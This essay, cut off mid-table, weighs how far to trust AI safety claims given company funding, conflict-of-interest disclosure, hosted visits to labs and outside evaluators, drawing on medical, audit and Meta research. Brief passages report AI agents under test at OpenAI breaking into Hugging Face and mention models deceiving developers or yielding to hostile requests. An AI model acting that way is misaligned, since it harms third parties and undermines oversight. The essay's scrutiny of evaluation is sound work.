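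Many readers never see the disclosure. *The role of trust in health communication* (McComas, 2008) describes an analysis of more than 1,000 newspaper stories about science, which found that journalists typically left out conflicts of interest that the scientists had disclosed in their papers. A funding note at the end of an AI evaluation report may therefore have little effect on public trust unless a reporter writes about it.

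### Is the discount deserved?

The best evidence on whether company funding biases research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers and found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favorable results 27 percent more often than other studies. The sponsored studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 34 percent more often, and their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader with time for only part of a sponsored study should therefore read the results before the conclusion.

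Standard quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Companies may get favorable results in ways these checks don't detect, such as leaving unfavorable trials unpublished. Some of the gap may also reflect companies' choice of promising drugs, as with the cancer-drug studies Goldman cites. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

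Barrios and colleagues combined 53 medical articles on the same question and found that the gap depends heavily on the type of study. Their odds ratios divide the odds of a pro-sponsor finding in sponsored studies by the odds in other studies. The last column of the table roughly estimates how much less value a sponsored study should have as evidence. The estimate applies the formula above to each odds ratio, again assuming that half of all claims are true, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate. It also assumes that the whole gap is bias.

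| Type of study | Odds ratio | Loss of value deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 1.26 | 10% |
| All types combined | 1.39 | 13% |
| Studies of cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 24% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 45% |

In a randomized trial, researchers usually have to fix their methods in advance. In an observational study, which analyzes what happened to people without assigning treatments, they can make many more choices after seeing the data. Barrios and colleagues found an average loss of value of 39 percent in their survey. On these figures, that discount is nearly large enough for a sponsored observational study but about four times too large for a sponsored randomized trial.

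Kesselheim's internists seem to have made the second mistake. They rated company-funded trials lower even when the trials were large and well designed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law center at Harvard, reported that this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigor should count for more than its funder. The numbers above support their view, at least for trials with methods of similar quality.

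AI safety research has no comparable body of evidence. Studies of company funding in AI have mostly measured how common it is. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the AI professors with traceable funding at four leading universities. This shows that company funding is common, but it doesn't measure how biased the funded work is.

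Until someone measures the bias directly, the medical figures suggest that company funding should lower trust in a test's results more when the testers had more choices to make. The reduction should be small if evaluators publish their questions, scoring rules and pass mark before they see the model, and large if they can try different prompts, rerun failed attempts and decide afterwards what counts as dangerous.

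Funding is only one way for a company to influence a study. Barrios and colleagues describe leaked Uber messages about an academic who had finished a paid study and wanted data for an independent, unpaid one. Some executives feared losing "editorial control". A senior colleague replied that the risk was low, because Uber could work with the academic on the framing and would decide what data to share. The unpaid study could truthfully have disclosed no funding.

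ANU Reporter (2024) describes another case, in which Meta-funded research on Facebook's algorithms and the 2020 US election at first looked reassuring. A later investigation suggested that the company had altered the algorithms and that this affected the results. The researchers had no part in the changes, so full disclosure of their funding would not have alerted readers. In the same article, Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, warns that people could come to associate AI research with industry interests, and that a scandal would then cause a steep loss of trust. Eom's prediction fits the model of Barrios and colleagues, in which readers who expect more conflicts of interest trust every paper less.

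### How disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is easy to adopt because nobody has to give up the conflicting interest. But it can change the behavior of both advisers and their listeners.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. Each guesser saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. When advisers earned more from guesses that were too high, some guessers received a note with the advice explaining how the adviser was paid, and others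 did not.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
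| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice by another $4 when guessers knew about the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. The average guess in the last column happens to be almost exactly right, because students tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up. But individual guesses were more scattered, so the typical error grew. The drop in guessers' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

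Cain and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 261 people, using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better than jars of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 if their incentive was secret and $255,000 if they had to disclose it.

There are two likely reasons. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less obliged to be impartial. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) calls these strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. For either reason, a professor who knows that a fee will be disclosed beneath a quotation might write "excellent safeguards" instead of "good safeguards". A professor who reports how many attacks succeeded has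 less room to exaggerate.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some were warned that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

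*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found in six experiments that disclosure could also make people trust advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. People can also worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety*, also by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that this worry arose whether the conflict was large or small and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but that it shrank when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

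The pressure to avoid offending a scientist probably matters little for most public endorsements, because a parent reading a professor's quotation isn't dealing with the professor in person. It could matter more for a school principal or an official who meets a company's paid adviser. They would feel less pressure if a third party listed the adviser's ties in a briefing paper than if the adviser disclosed them face to face.

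Some disclosures even make the speaker more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure of a conflict as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. AI companies' advisers are well placed to benefit from this effect, because a line such as "member of OpenAI's expert council" discloses a tie but also sounds like a qualification.

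*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker are not convinced, because they think those experiments made it unrealistically obvious which advisers were lying. Advisers often knew the narrow range in which the true value lay and gave a figure outside it, so listeners who later learned the truth could catch them. Real experts with conflicts of interest more often believe what they say, and nobody can prove them wrong.

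Cain worked on the original experiments and so has a professional stake in this dispute, but readers can check the argument against the experiments' designs. The argument also suggests that disclosure and reputation do more to keep a paid scientist careful when rivals can test the safety claim than when the claim is vague praise. However, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider, and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They add that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

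### FrontierMath and late discovery

The best-known dispute over undisclosed funding in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The research organization Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians to test the strongest AI models. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but AI companies use ability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so the same questions about funding and access apply to both kinds of test.

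| When | What contributors and readers learned |
|---|---|
| While mathematicians were writing problems | Epoch told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but not which one. Others heard nothing. |
| November 2024 | Epoch published the benchmark and a paper about it, neither of which mentioned OpenAI. The best models solved under 2 percent of the problems. |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. A revised version of Epoch's paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. |
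| January 2025 | After an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding, Epoch confirmed it and said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. |

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

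In its December announcement, OpenAI reported a record score on a test that it had paid for and whose answers it mostly held. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the score may have been entirely honest. But readers couldn't judge how likely that was, because the acknowledgment in the revised paper didn't mention OpenAI's access.

Epoch later published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but about 50, which Epoch held back to test models independently. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding, data access and intended uses. In April 2025 it ran its own test of the public version of o3, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. The December figure could still be accurate, because Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems,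 and the public model was not identical to the one OpenAI had tested in December.

Of these changes, holding back solutions does the most to reduce the conflict of interest, because it lets Epoch check a score without relying on OpenAI's promise. Naming the funder only alerts readers that the score may need checking.

Prompt disclosure would also have let the mathematicians refuse, ask for better terms or accept before they started work. By January, OpenAI already had the problems. Some contributors said afterwards that they might not have taken part had they known about OpenAI's access.

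Late discovery of funding causes readers to make two opposite errors. Those who saw the 25 percent figure and never heard about the funding trust it too much, and some who did hear may remember the figure but forget the reason to doubt it, as in the sleeper effect. Others may become too suspicious of the organization's unrelated work. Suppose readers at first think that one in ten of an evaluator's projects has hidden company money, and after a revelation think that half do. If conflicted work deserves 39 percent less trust, their trust in a project with no company money should fall by about 16 percent.

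Barrios and colleagues measured only the milder case, in which participants knew that nearly all the authors had disclosed their conflicts. When a conflict comes out late, readers also learn that someone hid it from them, so the damage is probably greater than 28 percent. A company that wants its evaluators to be believed therefore has a self-interested reason to keep secrecy clauses out of the evaluators' contracts.

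## What do hosted visits do to visitors and to their readers?

A company can also win a scientist over by inviting them to its offices, arranging the travel, making introductions and serving dinner, all without paying a fee or funding research. People who tour nuclear sites tend to leave with a better opinion of nuclear power, and doctors who accept trips or meals from drug companies tend to prescribe more of those companies' drugs. Neither pattern shows that these people became better judges of reactors or medicines.

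A hosted visit can change a visitor's mind in three ways. The visitor may learn something true, such as how staff decide whether to delay a release. The visitor may start to like the hosts or feel obliged to them. And because the hosts decide what to show, even an attentive and impartial visitor may draw the wrong conclusion. Only the learning makes the visitor's later report more reliable. But all three can happen in the same visit, and studies of real visits have mostly failed to separate them.

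### Trips, meals and small gifts

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, studied prescribing after a drug company flew doctors to all-expenses-paid symposia at popular vacation spots. They followed two drugs that hospitals could give only intravenously, so they could measure the doctors' use from pharmacy stock records. Average use of the first drug rose from 81 units in the 22 months before its symposium to 272 units in the 17 months after. Use of the second rose from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals across the country did not follow the same pattern over those months.

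The researchers also interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium. Most of those who attended believed such a trip would not affect what they prescribed.

The study covers only two drugs, and nobody assigned doctors to the trips at random, so the company may have invited doctors who were about to adopt the drugs anyway. The symposia also taught the doctors about the drugs, so some of the extra use may have been medically appropriate. But if the trips caused even part of the increase, the doctors misjudged their own susceptibility. A scientist who says that a free flight to an AI company made no difference may also be sincerely mistaken.

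Much cheaper hospitality is also associated with differences in prescribing. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, DeJong and colleagues (2016) used records on about 280,000 American physicians and four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the drug companies' payments to these physicians were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had accepted a single meal promoting the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin had 18 percent higher odds of choosing it over its rivals. For the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the odds were more than twice as high. These figures don't isolate the effect of the food, because sales representatives may bring lunch mainly to doctors who already like the product, and they talk about it over the meal.

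*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) isolates the effect of a gift in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of somebody else. One producer could give the participant a small gift, which revealed nothing about either product and created no prospect of future business. Participants still strongly favored the producer who gave the gift, even though the person they were choosing for bore the cost. They knew why they had received the gift. Neither disclosing the gift nor limiting its size removed the effect.

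A scientist who writes about a company after visiting it is in a similar position to these participants, because readers are the ones harmed if the report is too kind. Unlike the participants, the scientist has a reputation to protect, which may weaken the temptation to favor the company.

### Tours of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has invited the public into its plants for decades, partly to reassure people about safety. For *Analysis on Effects of Visiting Nuclear Power Plant* (2008), Kim surveyed 1,372 people who toured South Korean plants between January and August 2007. Their average score on an index of "understanding" rose from 3.96 before the visit to 4.24 after it. Kim doesn't give the range of the scale, so it is hard to tell whether a rise of 0.28 is large.

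The group that included academics, journalists and politicians gained the most, at 0.35. People who lived near the plants gained the least, at 0.20, although they seem to have started with the highest scores and so had less room to rise. Kim recommended more visits for the first group, which makes sense for a publicity program because academics and journalists pass their impressions on to others. But this group's large gain fits poorly with the earlier finding that people who know more about a subject respond less to a source. Kim classed the group as knowledgeable but not personally involved, and perhaps a visit impresses an expert in another field who has no stake in the matter more than a written account would.

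Kim worked for the Korea Nuclear Energy Foundation, which ran the tours. The paper reports no comparison group of people who stayed at home, so opinion may have been improving anyway, or visitors may have given the answers they thought their hosts wanted. The visitors had also agreed to come, and people who refuse such invitations might react differently.

A smaller American study has the same problems. For *Does a visit to EBR-I improve perceptions of nuclear power?* (2022), an intern at Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research center, polled 162 visitors to the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I over one week. It was the first reactor to produce usable electricity and has been a museum since 1975. The visit appeared to improve their view of nuclear power. But the US Energy Department's nuclear office sponsored the work, and tourists who stop at a reactor museum on their summer vacation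 are probably more curious about nuclear power than most people.

Neither study shows that visitors learned the plants were safe. Only one of the six items in Kim's index concerned understanding plant safety. The others included interest in nuclear energy, its image, trust in its workers and support for using it. Someone who met friendly engineers and enjoyed the day could score higher on most of these without learning anything about plant safety.

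Even a question purely about safety would not show whether tours teach people to judge safety or merely please them. If tours teach people to judge safety, visitors should leave a well-run plant more confident and a badly run plant less confident. If tours merely please people, confidence should rise at both. Telling these apart requires tours of good and bad plants, and an independent record of which is which. The Idaho reactor is a small example of the problem. Part of its core melted during an experiment in 1955, yet it is now a pleasant museum to visit.

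### What the host leaves out

The sociologist Paul Hollander described a far more extreme kind of hosted visit in *Political Pilgrims* (1981), a study of Western intellectuals who toured the Soviet Union, China and Cuba and came home admiring them. Hollander called the hosts' methods the "techniques of hospitality". The hosts gave their guests comfort and flattering personal attention, and controlled the itinerary so that they saw model farms, schools and prisons. Hollander thought the guests' existing beliefs mattered even more. Many had lost faith in their own societies and arrived hoping to find a better one.

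In 1944, US Vice President Henry Wallace visited Magadan, the port that served the Kolyma labor camps. The authorities had taken down watchtowers and kept prisoners out of sight, and Wallace came home praising the region's development. He admitted in 1952 that he had not known what he was looking at.

An AI company can give a visitor the wrong idea without staging anything, just by scheduling the visit around its best team. Suppose a lab has ten safety procedures, of which nine work if the lab is careful and four work if it is careless. A visitor who thinks the lab is equally likely to be either kind watches three procedures, and all three work.

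If the visitor picked the three procedures at random, all three would work 70 percent of the time at the careful lab and about 3 percent of the time at the careless one. Seeing all three work should then make the visitor about 95 percent confident that the lab is careful. If the lab picked them, either kind of lab could find three that work, so the visitor should stay at 50 percent. Seeing just one randomly picked procedure work should raise the visitor's confidence to 69 percent, which makes it stronger evidence than three working procedures picked by the lab.

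The careful lab could prove that it is careful by showing a fifth working procedure, because the careless lab doesn't have a fifth. In practice, a visitor seldom knows how many good examples a careless lab could show, so even a long tour may not reveal whether a lab is careful.

Bad news from a hosted visit is more informative than good news. If one of the three procedures fails even though the lab chose it, the lab either has very few that work or doesn't know which ones do. A guest's criticism therefore deserves more attention than praise, especially if the guest hopes to be invited back.

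### What a visitor can vouch for

Visits are still useful for some claims, because a reporter or scientist at an office can observe things that no system card contains. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?*, for instance, describes Anthropic employees gossiping about the company's chatbot the way people at other technology companies gossip about executives. Joshua Batson, a mathematician and researcher at Anthropic, usually says "please" and "thank you" to Claude at home. Such details are decent evidence of how staff regard the model but little evidence of how it will behave.

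The table sorts some common safety claims by how well a short visit can support them.

| Claim | What a visitor can find out | What the visit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a safety team | Whether its members exist and can explain their work | Whether managers act on their advice |
| Staff use a certain safety procedure | What it looks like in practice, and some past records if the company shares them | Whether staff still use it when a launch is running late |
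| Staff take the risks seriously | A fair impression, after several hours of conversation | Whether they have judged the risks correctly |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | That it refused the ones in the demonstration | How often it gives in to requests that hostile users invent |
| The model will behave safely after release | Very little | How it responds to new users and tools, and what later updates change |

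Visitors can't verify the last two claims, mainly because failures that matter can be rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in a hundred, a rate that would be alarming in a product with millions of users. A visitor who watched it handle twenty such requests, drawn at random, would still have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the company chose the requests, as it did for the Nobel laureate, seeing no failures would be even weaker evidence of safety. Embedded assessors can at least run many more tests and come back when the model changes.

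### Anthropic's invited scholars

The best-documented visits by scholars to an AI company in 2025 and 2026 were to Anthropic, whose guests were mainly clergy, theologians, philosophers and ethicists. There seems to be no equally detailed public account of a company inviting natural scientists to inspect its safety work.

In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders and academics spent parts of two days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to a *Washington Post* report republished by Beliefnet (2026). They discussed how Claude should respond to grieving or suicidal users, how it should regard being shut down, and whether it could be called a "child of God". They also had a private dinner with senior researchers. One participant said the guests spent the most time with the interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models.

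Some guests had wondered beforehand whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then fighting the Trump administration over limits on military use of its technology. All four participants who spoke to the *Post* left believing that Anthropic's leaders and researchers genuinely wanted outside help to make AI more beneficial.

One guest, Greg Cootsona, described his visit in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Cootsona is a Presbyterian minister who runs AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics. Participants followed the Chatham House Rule, which let him report what people discussed but not who took part. Staff told the visitors about despondent messages that Claude had produced, including "I have uninstalled myself again." The staff seemed pained by the way some users abuse Claude. Cootsona concluded that the staff were humble and doing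 "remarkable work".

Cootsona's notes repeatedly record Anthropic staff saying how grateful they were to have the visitors there, and he hopes that he and his colleagues will stay in conversation with the company. That hope gives him a mild incentive to write kindly. But he also doubted whether Claude could combine Christian and Buddhist advice for a despairing user, as someone had suggested, and he was unsure what would follow even if Anthropic took all of his group's advice.

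Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that a second meeting, in late April, included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, among others. Elizabeth Dias of *The New York Times* later interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had been involved in Anthropic's efforts. Her report, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), says that Anthropic paid for dinner at an expensive tasting-menu restaurant in San Francisco one April evening. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, had spent the day trying to convince the guests that AI models could display humanlike behavior and expressions resembling feelings.

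Many of the people Dias interviewed had arrived skeptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness. After a series of meetings and conversations, some remained uneasy about the idea, but many were ready to take it seriously, and at least a few were convinced. The interviews can't show how much of this change came from evidence and how much from spending time with persuasive and evidently sincere people. AI consciousness is not itself a safety claim, but the case is relevant because it shows that thoughtful skeptics can change their minds about a technical question in a setting that the company controls.

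Readers can't easily check how a guest reached an opinion. Anthropic required many participants to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research. Technology companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such agreements, and these evidently left guests free to give their opinions. But if unpublished research helped persuade a guest, the public hears the guest's new opinion without the evidence behind it. Even the examples that guests can repeat came from Anthropic. Nobody can tell from a handful of despondent messages how often Claude writes them.

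It is also unclear who paid for the travel. Dias describes Anthropic as "shuttling in" scholars from around the world, which suggests that the company arranged at least some trips, but not necessarily that it paid for them. Cootsona doesn't mention costs, and neither does Anthropic's announcement, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which describes meetings with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

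### Does sincerity matter?

The guests most often vouched for Anthropic's good intentions. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended in March, told Scientific American that the meetings were sincere, as far as he could tell, and not "ethics washing". He argued that religious thinkers would quickly spot a fake and that the backlash would be hard to recover from.

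Green's argument has some force, because keeping up a pretense through two days of questions is harder than writing a press release, and a visitor could notice it. But the staff who meet guests may be sincere while other people decide when to release a model. Sincere researchers can also be mistaken about whether their methods work. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She suggests looking instead at whether their actions are ethical and at what their business model rewards. Her approach is better for judging safety claims, because developers' good intentions don't protect users when a model fails.

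Who gets invited also matters. Cootsona's invitation came by email, and Green's came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What is Anthropic?* reports that Green also joined several Catholic scholars in filing a court brief on Anthropic's behalf in its dispute with the Trump administration. Nothing suggests that the visit led him to do so. Readers who see a guest's praise would benefit from knowing about such support, even when there are good reasons for it. Green also said that the company has blind spots.

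The meetings may have helped improve safety, even if they are weak evidence that Claude is safe. Anthropic reports that a discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led it to try giving Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though the company was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The scholars contributed an idea, but the claim that it works rests on Anthropic's own tests, and their involvement doesn't make those results more reliable.

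Sometimes the visitors do most of the explaining. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said that American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would slow down if the United States did. Guests at such a meeting can learn what worries the staff, but they don't inspect anything, so a photograph of them there shouldn't count as an endorsement of the company's models.

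### How readers react to a paid trip

No published experiment appears to have measured how readers respond when a visitor's report discloses that the company paid for the travel. The closest case in AI is the public reaction to a trip that had little to do with safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a group of online creators to a luxury resort in New York's Hudson Valley, where they tried its new ChatGPT Work tools, met a beekeeper and ate farm-to-table dinners. Rooms there can cost more than $2,000 a night, according to The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*. Sataua (2026) reports in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* that OpenAI called such collaborations standard practice in the technology industry.

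It was obvious who was paying for the trip. According to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*, one creator wrote that ChatGPT "flew me out" for its first brand trip, the top comment on another's video joked about selling one's soul for two nights in a cabin, and a third deleted a post after hostile replies. But the comments under the "flew me out" post were mostly positive, at least when the outlet looked. The episode can't show how much less people believed the creators, because commenters are not a representative sample and many of these were angry about data centers and jobs rather than the free trip.

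OpenAI also wouldn't say how many people it had invited or how many had declined. Those numbers would help readers judge how much weight to give the cheerful posts, just as it would help to know how many scientists a company consulted before quoting one.

A closer parallel to a safety tour is a trip hosted by the clothing company SHEIN in 2023, when its working practices were controversial. SHEIN flew influencers to factories in Guangzhou, China. Straight Arrow News reports that commenters accused the company of showing its guests a sanitized version of those practices, and that at least one influencer ended her relationship with SHEIN after the backlash. The critics objected to what SHEIN had chosen to show as well as to who had paid.

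Visible luxury may alarm people more than modest hospitality that is just as influential. Anthropic reportedly held a dinner for creators and Microsoft hosted a Super Bowl trip, but according to The Week, neither provoked a reaction comparable to the one over OpenAI's retreat. One critic of the retreat said that a creator dinner with Claude would not bother her in the same way. Yet in DeJong and colleagues' records, meals worth less than $20 were associated with noticeable differences in doctors' prescribing. If a cheap dinner can also sway a writer, readers who react only to resort stays will miss much of the influence they are worried about.

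Studies of research funding give conflicting hints about what a proper experiment would find. People reacted strongly when Barrios and colleagues asked them directly about a conflict of interest, but the Dutch psychiatrists, who had to notice the disclosure themselves, hardly reacted. A line such as "the company paid for my flight and hotel" might have little effect at the end of an article and a large one in the headline. It might even add authority by showing that the author was there.

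Some writers routinely disclose such benefits. The technology writer Simon Willison keeps a public list of travel, accommodation, event access and other benefits connected to his writing, including a free ticket from Microsoft to a 2025 conference. Readers can use the list to check his writing for signs of obligation, such as gentler coverage of the companies on it.

To judge a scientist's report of a hosted visit, readers need to know who chose the itinerary, what the scientist asked to see, and which requests the company refused, as well as who paid. Disclosing the funding alone would not reveal what the host left out, because a scientist who buys the plane ticket but follows the company's itinerary sees the same things as one whose trip the company paid for.

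## Do outside evaluators deserve more trust than quoted experts?

Outside evaluators usually deserve more trust than quoted experts, because they test a system themselves and report what they find. But if the company chooses them, pays them and edits their reports, their approval may deserve little more trust than a quotation. The clearest evidence comes from factory inspections in India, where auditors became far more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 have some protections, but the companies still choose them and decide what they see.

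### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants that tested the effect of removing this conflict of interest.

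About half of the plants, picked at random, kept the usual system. The other half got a new one:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, a step called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks.

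Under the usual system, auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit, regardless of the true levels. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal.

A clean report under the usual system therefore gave almost no information. Out of 100 plants, 41 met the particulate limit and auditors passed 93, so a plant that passed had a 44 percent chance of meeting the limit, compared with 41 percent for a plant picked at random. If the new system removed 80 percent of the 52 false passes, about 51 plants would pass, and each would have an 80 percent chance of meeting the limit. This rough estimate assumes that auditors never failed a plant that met the limit, and that the 80 percent reduction, an average over several pollutants,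 holds for particulates too.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms of the job evidently mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about serious violations.

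Every plant in the new system got all of the changes, so the experiment can't show which one helped most. Back-checks also need something that two people can measure and agree on. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model has tried to deceive its developers.

### Unpaid academics at Meta

Researchers who refuse a company's money still aren't independent if the company holds the data. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced a partnership with 17 academics to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. The two lead academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, had picked the other 15. Facebook covered the cost of the research but did not pay the academics. It promised not to veto any paper, and it agreed to register the hypotheses in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. It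 could review papers only to remove confidential or personal information.

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. Wagner sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he found the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he advised against using the partnership as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

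The academics made the final decisions about research design and the content of the papers. But Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. The academics checked code and sometimes watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had users' raw data on their own computers.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one episode that fits this description, Meta refused a team's request for data on who follows whom. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

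Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. Those experiments were also the quickest to analyze, so the academics had good reason to agree. Still, the first four papers led to headlines such as "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics" in *The Atlantic*.

The academics had no control over what Meta said about their work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research finding little sign that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarization. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation. Wagner agreed that parts of the statement went beyond the papers and pointed out that no serious critic had blamed social media alone. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and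 Tucker protested.

The argument resumed in May 2024, when a fifth paper reported that leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election hardly changed people's polarization, compared with leaving for only one week. Meta said that this was consistent with the earlier findings of little impact. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes one of the paper's researchers, the economist Matthew Gentzkow, as saying that the paper could not settle whether social media had caused polarization over a decade. Even when outside scientists control everything a paper says, the company can still present it as an endorsement of a claim it doesn't make.

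Not all evaluators can afford to work for free. Wagner noted that the academics could refuse Meta's money because their universities could pay for research assistants and even a public relations firm. Scholars in poorer countries often lack that support. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would avoid both problems by paying evaluators without making them depend on the company.

### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

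In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so a test of its public products would have missed them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that companies' published evaluations may not represent how they actually use their models. The evaluation organization Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise long before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the July incident supports it.

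Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on September 12 to give an outside evaluation team desks, badges, and access to the company's training and safety procedures. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the team could publish key findings about risks, incidents and practices without editorial control from Anthropic, and could report what access it had and hadn't received. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea within hours and said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too.

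In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four organizations whose staff would become embedded assessors.

| Organization | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
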